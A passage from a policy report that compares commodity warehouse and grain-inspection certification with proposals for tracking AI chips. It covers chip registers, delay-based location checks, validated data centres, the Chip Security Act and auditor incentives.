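This year the LME considered a simpler rule that would require a warehouse to ship 1.5% of its stock every day. At that rate a full warehouse could empty in 67 working days, whatever its size. But a warehouse with 1.5 million tonnes would have to ship 22,500 tonnes a day, or 900 truckloads of 25 tonnes. Many respondents said trucks, labour and roads could not handle this volume, and in July the LME decided to keep the existing rules. The LME receives 1.1% of the rent on warranted metal, including metal in queues, though it says this does not influence its decisions.

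An AI chip would lose much of its value during a two-year queue to leave a warehouse, whereas aluminium does not deteriorate. Owners would be unwilling to store chips in a warehouse that might not release them promptly. A government might prefer slower release, because a waiting period would give it time to object before the chips left.

### How much metal the failures affected

Fraud in LME warehouses looks rare relative to the amount of metal they hold. The stones found in Rotterdam replaced 0.14% of the nickel on warrant, and a full check of the other bags found no more. Much larger frauds have happened outside the system. In February 2023, a month before the LME's discovery, the trading house Trafigura disclosed that it might lose $577 million on nickel cargoes, some of which turned out to contain no nickel. That is almost 500 times the value of the nickel missing in Rotterdam. The comparison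 favours approved warehouses but is inexact, because far more nickel passes through private trade in a year than sits in LME warehouses.

The clean result in 2023 also came mostly from warehouse companies inspecting their own stock. The queues were a large failure. When they were at their worst, more than half of the LME's aluminium was in Detroit and Vlissingen, where owners faced long waits.

Traders can tolerate a failure rate of 0.14% because insurance can cover the loss. If an export official lost track of the same share of a million AI chips, about 1,400 would be missing. Just over half that many H100s would reach the computing limit in the US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

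Export control depends on knowing who the customer is, so officials would also need information that the LME has chosen not to require in a market where anyone may own copper. In its 2014 draft, the LME wanted confirmation that a new location's laws did not oblige anyone to keep lists of metal owners, report sales inside the warehouse or obtain export licences. LMEsword records an account holder for each warrant, who may be a broker acting for a customer whose name is not in the register.

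## Approved data centres and checks on where chips are

A metal exchange protects its stock by approving the warehouses that hold it. The equivalent for AI chips is the data centre, which already has guards, locked rooms and staff who know where each server is. A government that approved the operator and checked its stock could let chips go there with less worry that they would be diverted.

In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an older programme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in certain countries. A validated end user may receive specified goods without a separate export licence for each shipment.

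### What a data centre had to show

According to BIS, a committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, chaired by Commerce, decides who joins the list. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that officials would consider an applicant's export record, its ties to US and foreign companies, its plans for the technology, and whether it would let US officials inspect the site. The applicant's national government would also have to give assurances to the US government. A successful applicant would get a letter listing the goods it could receive and any conditions.

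Under BIS rules, an applicant that isn't approved can still seek ordinary licences, so it loses only a faster route to chips. The list therefore has less force than the LME's, since nobody can put copper on warrant in an unapproved warehouse.

BIS published much more detailed guidelines in January 2025 as part of the AI diffusion rule. The table compares BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* with the LME's warehouse rules.

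| | LME warehouse | Validated data centre, 2025 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | Staff weigh the metal and inspect it visually | The operator keeps a chain of custody, takes an inventory, and reports theft, loss or tampering within 30 days |
| Regular count | An independent auditor, at least once a year | The operator, every February and August |
| Independent review | Stock | Computer and site security, once a year |
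| Use of the goods | None of the LME's business | Limits on training advanced models, and a ban on uses such as unlawful surveillance |
| Penalty | No new warrants | Loss of approved status, refusal of licences |

The guidelines also required a 24-hour patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and banned windows in the server areas. Operators had to report all but very small ownership stakes held by Chinese companies. An operator from a close ally with the broadest kind of approval could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any single country outside the allied group.

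These are strict conditions for keeping intruders out, but the operator supplied its own chip count every six months. BIS could audit the records and the site, though the guidelines set no schedule for audits. The yearly outside review dealt with security, so a site could pass it even if its chip count was wrong.

### From approved sites to approved owners

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule and announced its withdrawal in May 2025, but left the text in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to decide whether the press release announcing the withdrawal was itself a rule.

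BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The effect on the data-centre programme, which is older than the diffusion rule, is less clear. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reads the November rule as removing the programme's framework altogether. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed "most" of the diffusion rule, which could leave the programme's simpler 2024 version in force.

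The chip makers Samsung and SK hynix had approved status under the older programme, but that status expired and BIS gave them annual licences instead, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). A company that builds a data centre to last 15 years might want more assurance that its approval will last before paying for the guards and audits.

The November rule relies more on who owns the chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter files reports, the first of which was due on 1 December, according to Gayed. Two identical data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if only one has an American parent. Checking ownership takes little work, and an American parent is easier to prosecute than a foreign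 one, but ownership doesn't show BIS how many chips are in either building.

### How many chips have gone astray

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled to China vary widely. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a much larger figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. An H100 site uses roughly one kilowatt per chip, which would make that about 1.5 million chips. The number would be smaller if many of them were newer chips, which use more power, and the total presumably covers several years.

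Court cases give a firmer minimum, if the charges hold up. In the Texas case where workers allegedly relabelled Nvidia GPUs, prosecutors described exports or attempted exports worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 over shipments that included 400 A100s. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* values the chips in the alleged conspiracy in the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion, which would be about 62,000 chips if each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000.

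The alleged conspiracy ran for more than a year, so it doesn't refute the lowest CNAS figure for 2024. But if one group could plan to move that many chips, it is hard to believe that all smugglers together moved only a few tens of thousands over the whole period. The range is wide because nobody keeps a complete list of where the chips are supposed to be.

### A register with random inspections

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposed such a list as part of a larger scheme to police AI training. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the neural network it was working on. Inspectors would choose chips at random and compare their records with the owner's account of what the owner had trained. A large secret training run would leave traces on many chips, so a modest sample would probably find it. But the sample would have to come from all of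 an owner's chips, which would mean tracking them from the factory.

Fist and Grunewald proposed a simpler scheme that year in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. It would use a register of chips and random inspections to check whether the chips were still where they should be. Inspectors would not have to know what a chip had computed, so the scheme could work with existing hardware.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check how a country uses AI chips, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warned that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. The draft treaty on superintelligence from the same year would extend the approved-warehouse idea to every cluster more powerful than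 about 16 H100s, gathering these clusters into sites that inspectors could monitor.

A register for export control would need less than that. Each entry could hold these details:

| Entry | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- |
| Model and public key | The maker |
| Owner | The seller and buyer, both of whom confirm each sale |
| Licence and intended site | The exporter |
| Server and board that hold the chip | The installer, with an update after every repair |
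| Date and result of the last check | The inspector |
| Status (in transit, stored, in use, under repair or scrapped) | The owner |

Such a list would most easily go out of date when chips are resold. The owner of LME copper sells it by transferring the warrant in LMEsword, so the sale itself updates the record, but a chip can be sold for cash without its entry changing. The registered owner would need a reason to report the sale, such as remaining liable for the chip until a buyer accepted the entry. Lenders could help by refusing to lend against unregistered chips, and they could use the register to check whether another lender had a claim.

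CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that one body know where each chip is meant to be, even after several sales. This body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. The alternative is to make each seller responsible for its own buyer, but then one careless reseller could cause chips to go untracked.

The register would need an entry for each part changed during a repair. If a workshop moved a processor to another board, the register would have to link the processor's key to the new board. If the maker replaced a faulty chip, the replacement would get a new entry, and the faulty chip's entry would stay open until the maker confirmed that the chip had been returned.

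Scrapping deserves the most suspicion, because an owner could explain any missing chip by saying it broke. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, about 9% a year, the owner of 10,000 H100s could plausibly report 900 as broken each year, more than the 760 or so that reach the computing limit in the November rule. Even at 3%, the figure would be 300. BIS asked for "verifiable" disposal in its 2025 guidelines but did not say how to verify it. A register could require the owner to return the scrapped processor, or to destroy it in front of an inspector who had read its markings and, if it still worked, checked its key.

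### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Random inspections need inspectors, and CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. A remote check could tell that officer which sites to visit. It builds on the signed reply that a chip gives with its device key, and adds a clock:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
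2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark works out how far a signal could have travelled in half the round-trip time.

If t is the round-trip time and v the highest possible speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip obeys:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

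Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious certifier would use that speed, because no link can be faster.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by any link |
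| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, because its reply cannot travel faster than light. Cables bend around coastlines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign, all of which add to the delay. The landmark should therefore repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which is the one least affected by congestion.

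A landmark in Singapore could be used to check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal travelling there and back at the speed of light would take a little over 13 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 8 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan, Shanghai or Beijing. The method is much harder to use in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China for any kind of link.

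Using several landmarks locates the chip more precisely than using one. Each reply places the chip within a circle around a landmark, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

The time a chip takes to sign also matters, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the fibre limit. Subtracting a typical signing time would be risky, because a chip that signed faster than expected could be farther away than the result allowed. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a better method in 1993. The device commits to secret bits, answers a series of very quick challenges, and then signs a record of the exchange, so the slow signature is not timed. AI chips would need to support this kind of exchange, which the standard attestation request does not include.

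A quick reply is good evidence that the chip's key is nearby, and therefore that the chip is too, unless someone has extracted the key. A slow reply proves little, because a bad connection could cause it. Silence is also ambiguous, because some chips will be boxed, broken or offline for ordinary reasons. If that were true of 1% of the chips in a register of a million, inspectors would have 10,000 silent chips to explain, and a smuggler's 1,000 would be only a small part of the list. Inspectors could narrow the list by looking for groups of chips from one site that stopped answering together.

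CSET compared timing with other forms of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. It judged the strongest practical combination to be a central timing system with physical inspections to follow up leads. This system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but CSET thinks its serious weaknesses have received too little attention.

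### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. When Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, it gave exporters 180 days to fit chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. A version the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August allowed a year, but still required a mechanism on the chip that "permits location verification", using technology that was feasible at the time.

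The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Site audits could satisfy the committee's text, so an exporter could rely on inspectors at the data centre instead of a signal from the chip. The bill is now closer to the approved-warehouse model used in commodity delivery.

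In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the act would join the Senate's annual defence bill. The Banking Committee chairman's approval on 3 December cleared the way for the act, but it is not yet law.

Nvidia has built its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia's location feature would use the delay in messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers to estimate which country the chip was in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. But IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, so that BIS can audit the identity and location of their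 chips.

The requirement might do more than the act in its first year, because the software already exists and Nvidia can make it a condition of sale. But it leaves out, as IANS describes it, buyers who keep chips for their own use and distributors who hold them in stock. Nvidia also decides which customers need checking, and it earns money from all of them. CSET proposes that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks to avoid this conflict of interest.

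### The argument over built-in controls

Supporters of the act say it would allow more exports. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let smugglers take more. Location checks would let BIS approve sales and concentrate on the suspicious ones. The November rule gives this argument some support. BIS had no reliable way to tell honest data centres in Malaysia from dishonest ones, and it put a licence requirement on the whole country, with an exception for American companies.

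There is also some evidence that the technology works. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, cites a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how the checks would perform against a hostile one. Several companies have signed a letter supporting the bill, but some of them sell tracking technology and would gain from a mandate.

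The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is easier to believe now that Nvidia requires neoclouds to use such a check.

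Nvidia's public objection was more about security than feasibility. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that a hidden control gives hackers a permanent target and customers a reason to distrust American hardware. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government design from the 1990s. It encrypted phone calls but let officials recover the keys, and researchers found flaws in it.

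Reber's article was a response to events in China, where the internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. The summons is therefore weak evidence of a flaw, but better evidence that a tracking law would give foreign governments an argument against American chips.

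The usual reply is that a location check needs no kill switch. The chip signs a random number, as it already does for attestation, and the landmark measures how long that took. Nobody gains the power to stop the chip or read the owner's data. Reber himself distinguished built-in controls from software that users can choose to turn on, such as a phone's "find my phone" function. These points answer the fear of sabotage fairly well, but users cannot choose whether to turn on a check that the law or Nvidia's sales terms require.

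The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on the design. A check that uses an existing signature adds little to the chip, while a monitoring program would itself have to be kept secure on every server. The central database would be a risk under either design, because an attacker could use it to find most of the world's AI computing power.

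The act would later have the Commerce Department study further protections, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill. This worries opponents because a buyer who accepts a timing check today cannot know whether the next version will be able to slow the chip down. Congress could meet that objection by limiting the mandate to verification and requiring a new law for anything more.

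### Renting a chip you never see

Location checks do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. US law allowed this for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and said so again in 2014. Introl reported in January that the House had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap. BIS then acted on its own in November.

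The new rule applies throughout a chip's life. A data centre that imported its chips legally needs a licence if it later starts renting capacity above the rule's limit to companies from China or another embargoed country. It needs one even if its owner bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

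An approved warehouse can show a metal owner the actual lot. A renter of computing capacity usually gets only a login. With the provider's cooperation, the renter can still check several things remotely:

- Attestation can confirm the chip's model and identity and the firmware it is running.
- A benchmark can show its speed, and a test across the whole cluster can show the speed of the network.
- A timed reply to the renter's own server can limit how far away the chip is.

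The renter cannot see who has physical access to the machine, how worn it is, or whether a lender could seize it. The checks also cover only the moment when the renter runs them. A provider could supply the right chips during an acceptance test and slower ones the following week. The renter can guard against this by repeating the checks at random times. If the provider substituted other hardware 10% of the time, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

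Reserved capacity creates a version of the double pledging at Qingdao. Suppose ten customers each reserve 100 GPUs, but use them only 70% of the time. The provider might buy 800 GPUs instead of 1,000 and hope that the customers are rarely all busy. If their schedules are independent, the chance that nine or ten want their GPUs at once is:

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

The provider would be unable to keep its promises about 15% of the time. The problem would be worse in practice, because customers tend to need capacity in the same weeks, for example when a rival releases a new model. Some overselling is harmless if the contract allows it and the price reflects it, as with airline seats, but it is fraud when each customer has paid for exclusive use.

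An attestation check would not show a customer that the provider had also promised the same chip to someone else at the same time, since any GPU that responds is real. Two customers who compared records might find the same identifiers in both, but this would not prove double-selling, because a provider can legitimately give the same chip to different people at different times. A certifier could settle the matter by challenging all 1,000 promised chips at once, which would produce responses signed with only 800 different keys. To prevent double-selling permanently, the register would have to record which customer had reserved each chip and for which hours, and refuse a second reservation for the same period. LMEsword does this for metal, but a warrant may stay unchanged for months, while a cloud provider can reassign a GPU every few minutes. Reservations of a week or more would be easier to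 register than hourly rentals.

A government adding up certificates would have the same problem. If both customers in the example reported the same 100 GPUs, its total would be 100 too high. The government should count chips at the provider and use the customers' figures only as a check.

Attestation identifies the chip, but the November rule also requires providers to identify the customer. They must check for direct and indirect ownership by companies from embargoed countries, based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS (2026) similarly requires Chinese companies that buy H200s to screen their own customers.

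These rules add something that no hardware check can, but they depend on what the provider knows. Banks and cloud providers can compare a customer's papers with a company register, but they can't easily identify an owner who has put the company in someone else's name. Large customers are easier to investigate than small ones. A customer renting 760 H100s at $3 an hour each pays about $20 million a year, enough to justify asking for audited accounts and calling the bank that sends the money.

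The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. To use this exception, a provider needs to know what its customer is computing, which confidential computing is designed to hide. The customer can confirm that the chip is genuine, but the provider has to take the customer's word for what the chip is running.

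## Who certifies, who pays and what stays outside the list

Chip owners and cloud providers will cooperate with a certifier only if they gain from it or lose by refusing. Metal and grain producers have mostly sought certificates voluntarily, because certified goods are easier to sell.

### Why sellers ask for a certificate

US law requires official inspection of most exported grain but leaves it optional for grain sold at home. But domestic sellers and buyers ordered more than half of all official inspections by volume in every year from 2015 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Grain Standards Act* (2025). They pay for inspection because private contracts use the official grades.

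A trusted certificate can change who bears a loss. Pirrong (1995), in *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions*, describes how British corn merchants' standard contracts once treated the American inspection certificate as final for grain from Illinois. The buyer had to accept the shipment even if seawater had damaged it on the way. Merchants bought Russian grain by sample instead.

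Export permission is the strongest incentive to have AI chips certified. An exporter cannot send H200s to China without a laboratory's confirmation, and Nvidia now requires location checks for foreign neoclouds. The US government could go further and give data centre owners in Malaysia a reason to invite inspectors in, by exempting certified sites from the licence requirement it imposed in November.

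Lenders could also demand certificates. On 10 August Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, as Markets Media (2026) reports. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the equipment is a good investment partly because owners can redeploy it. A lender who seizes chips from a bankrupt borrower needs them to be redeployable, and also needs to know which chips they are and where to find them.

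Grain elevators offer a precedent for voluntary certification. Under the US Warehouse Act, an elevator could volunteer for federal licensing and surprise inspections, which made its receipts good security for a bank loan. GAO's *Assessment of the National Grain Inspection System* counted about 1,480 licensed elevators in 1975, out of roughly 8,500 nationwide. Some of the others had state licences, but the low number suggests easier borrowing does not persuade everyone to accept inspectors.

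Insurers would probably help less. They could offer cheaper theft cover for chips that pass location checks, but an owner who secretly sells chips to a smuggler has no reason to file a claim.

Marketplaces have their own reasons to check quality. In July Compute Exchange opened a market for used GPUs, where it tests the machines before matching buyers with sellers. Architect's plan to convert futures into actual computing capacity would also give providers a reason to prove what they can deliver. Buyers in both cases want to know whether the chips work, but may not care whether they were exported legally from Taiwan.

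### How Chicago's inspectors lost the trade's trust

Most members of the Chicago Board of Trade had no reason to favour high or low grades, but the warehousemen did. Five partnerships controlled all 17 of the city's grain elevators, and the Board's inspectors could enter only with the owners' consent.

Pirrong describes how the elevators profited. Inspectors graded grain too low when it arrived and, under pressure from the operators, too high when it left. Some elevators had equipment for siphoning grain back out of a ship or railway car they had just loaded. At least once, warehousemen sold receipts for grain they did not have, announced that the grain in store was spoiling, and bought the receipts back cheaply when the price fell.

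American Heritage (1964), a history magazine, describes one of these firms, Munn & Scott, whose senior partner was president of the Board in 1860. The next year, critics accused warehousemen of hiding spoiled wheat among good grades. The Board appointed a committee to investigate, then suppressed the committee's report. When the *Chicago Tribune* suggested that the report incriminated elevator owners, Munn & Scott had the paper's reporters expelled from Board meetings.

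The Board tried for years to negotiate better inspection. It could not credibly threaten a boycott, because more than 800 grain traders depended on the elevators for their living and any of them could profit by ignoring it. So the merchants joined with farmers and asked the state to intervene. An 1871 law put grain inspection under state control, limited storage charges and created a commission to enforce the rules.

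The warehousemen at first ignored the law. In 1872 Munn & Scott agreed to let the Board's inspectors measure its grain, but asked them to inspect its elevators last. The firm used the time to build false floors near the tops of several bins and cover them with grain. The inspectors recorded the bins as full and discovered the deception only after an employee revealed it. Receipts for 300,000 bushels were not backed by any grain.

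Munn & Scott went bankrupt that year after a failed attempt to corner wheat. The legal challenge to the state's law continued under the elevators' new owners, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877. Pirrong reports that by 1875, two years before the ruling, all major markets accepted certificates from Chicago's new inspection as final.

Pirrong concludes that private certifiers succeed when everyone whose cooperation they need gains from the rules. In New York in the 1870s, railways and grain merchants both saved money through a system for grading the grain in each railcar, and it ran smoothly for decades. In Chicago, the elevator owners stood to lose from the rules, and the Board of Trade could neither compensate nor punish them.

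Different claims about chips may need different certifiers. An honest cloud provider and its customers both gain from a reliable speed test, so a private body could probably run one. A location check offers little to a reseller who profits from not questioning buyers, so the law would have to require it, or a chipmaker would have to be willing to refuse sales without it.

### Bribery at the ports

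State or federal authority alone did not keep inspectors honest. From 1916 the US Department of Agriculture wrote the grades and licensed the inspectors, but the inspectors worked for other organisations. By July 1975 these numbered 111: 23 state bodies, 41 trade groups and 47 private firms.

The law barred inspectors from having a financial interest in grain companies, but it did not bar grain companies from having one in inspection agencies. At one agency, grain company officials held four of the seven seats on the board that appointed the chief inspector, and three of their companies were also the agency's customers. Other agencies had started with loans of $10,000 to $30,000 from companies whose grain they would inspect.

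Some of the corruption was petty. One grain company admitted that inspectors had received cash, liquor and tickets to sporting events. Under the regulations, grain that an inspection agency took as samples belonged to the company, but over ten years the company's staff paid $47,523 for 17,743 bushels of it, and agency employees shared the money.

Federal grand juries issued 124 indictments between 1974 and 1976, for offences including bribery, false grading and short weights. By 1977 courts had convicted 93 of the 94 people charged and all 14 firms. The country also lost sales because of the scandal. When GAO asked buyers in nine countries about American grain, many believed they regularly received less than they had paid for. Some had cut their purchases and a few had stopped buying.

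GAO recommended an almost entirely federal system, while the Ford administration wanted to keep the existing structure with tougher penalties. Congress compromised with the Grain Standards Act of 1976, which created the Federal Grain Inspection Service and allowed only federal or state inspectors to certify exports. Private agencies could still inspect grain inland, but grain companies and boards of trade could no longer sponsor them. Each area would normally have a single agency, so that sellers could not shop around for a generous grade.

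In January 1978 the new service's Washington office still had only 65% of its planned staff, according to GAO's *Progress and Problems in Implementing the Grain Standards Act of 1976* (1978). A year later, GAO's *Federal Export Grain Inspection and Weighing Programs* found some improvement, but also standards that were too lenient and certificates that did not always disclose insects or low-quality grain. In 1980 GAO described inspectors who illegally adjusted results that fell close to a grade line, usually in favour of the elevator company that had requested and paid for the inspection.

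Exporters still pay for inspections, though they cannot choose the inspector. Fees save taxpayers money but tie the certifier's budget to the volume of trade. The service must hold reserves to cover three to six months of costs, but at least one of its accounts fell short every year from 2021 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. A chip certifier that relied on fees from H200 exports would have lost its income in November, when Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China.

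### An experiment with who pays

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the inspected party no longer chooses or pays the inspector. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where the more polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution.

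Gujarat already had safeguards that looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

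| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay depended on how well readings matched the repeats |

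In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so rewarding accuracy cost the fund nothing extra.

Under the old rules, 29% of pollution readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Misreporting was worse for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true share was 59%. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% there, as Duflo and colleagues report in a summary of the study.

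Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, a drop of 23 percentage points. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more accurately under the new ones, so the improvement in reporting came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

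The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce each other. Repeat measurements, for example, do little good if a plant can still hire an auditor known to be lenient.

Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds such evaluations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. Industry can therefore pay for audits without controlling the results, provided that it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

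The US rule on H200 exports looks more like Gujarat's old system, because the exporter chooses the laboratory and pays it. The sums are also much larger. A shipment of 10,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each is worth $250 million, so an exporter could offer a laboratory 1% of that, or $2.5 million, for a favourable report. The threat of disqualification has to outweigh such an offer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could copy the Gujarat reform by assigning laboratories at random, setting their fee and having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeat tests would expose a dishonest laboratory more clearly than they did in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke varies from week to week while a chip at fixed settings gives nearly the same result each time. The second laboratory would have to run its tests before the chips left the country.

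Random assignment would be less effective if only two or three laboratories could do the work, because a chip exporter could cultivate all of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, so a plant could not easily do the same.

### Lists as instruments of policy

A list that controls access to a market can be used for more than ensuring quality. In 2019 the LME announced that every listed brand would have to show that it sourced its metal responsibly, in line with OECD guidance. The main concerns were conflict, human rights abuses and corruption in the supply chain.

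LME (2019) gave an ethical reason and a commercial one, and both depend on the seller's right to choose which listed brand to deliver. Buyers cannot refuse it, so they might have to accept metal from a mine that uses forced labour. If buyers shun such metal, it becomes the cheapest to deliver and lowers the exchange's price for everyone.

Producers could comply in three ways:

- pass an audit against a recognised industry or company standard
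- complete the LME's own risk assessment and have an auditor check it
- complete the same assessment, have the LME review it, and let the exchange publish the result

Only producers whose assessment revealed no warning signs could use the second or third route. The third was the cheapest, and the LME phased in publication to give smaller producers time to prepare. It would release only summary statistics for the first two years, anonymous reports for the next two, and named reports from 31 December 2026. It took six years, or about three generations of AI chips, to get from the first survey of producers in 2017 to the audit deadline at the end of 2023.

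After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, London's gold and metal bodies had to decide faster, and they reacted differently. LBMA, the gold body, suspended all six Russian refiners on its lists within two weeks, but vaults could still accept bars made before the suspension. Russian gold went to other buyers, for example in the United Arab Emirates.

The LME consulted its market that autumn and decided not to ban Russian metal, because many customers still planned to buy it. Other buyers avoided it, so sellers delivered it to the exchange. By March 2024 about nine-tenths of the aluminium available in LME warehouses was Russian. In April the United States and Britain imposed new restrictions, and the LME then barred Russian aluminium, copper and nickel produced on or after 13 April.

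The LME's caution is understandable, because Russia supplied a large share of the world's aluminium and, by banning it, a private company would have been setting sanctions policy that governments had not yet agreed on. A private certifier of AI chips would face the same pressure whenever Washington and its allies disagreed about a country. If it waited for governments to decide, chips that other buyers avoided might build up among those it certified, as Russian aluminium did in LME warehouses.

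Courts also limit what an exchange can do. When the LME adopted its rule to shorten warehouse queues in 2013, Rusal applied for judicial review, a procedure in which English courts examine whether a body with public functions has acted lawfully. Rusal argued that the consultation was unfair because the LME had not asked about an obvious alternative, banning or capping the rent that metal owners paid while queuing.

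The High Court agreed with Rusal in March 2014, days before the rule was due to start. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision that October because it found that the LME could consult on its preferred option without presenting every alternative. The rule took effect in February 2015, ten months late. The case also delayed other reforms. In November 2014 the LME said it could not yet reconsider limits on rent because Rusal was seeking permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

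Rusal lost its legal challenge but still gained a ten-month delay. A chip maker could also sue a private certifier to gain time, and a similar delay would cover much of the period in which a chip leads the market. US law shields most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a government certifier could act faster. But foreign companies would have less protection against unfair treatment, and so less reason to trust the certifier's decisions.

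### Chips that nobody offers

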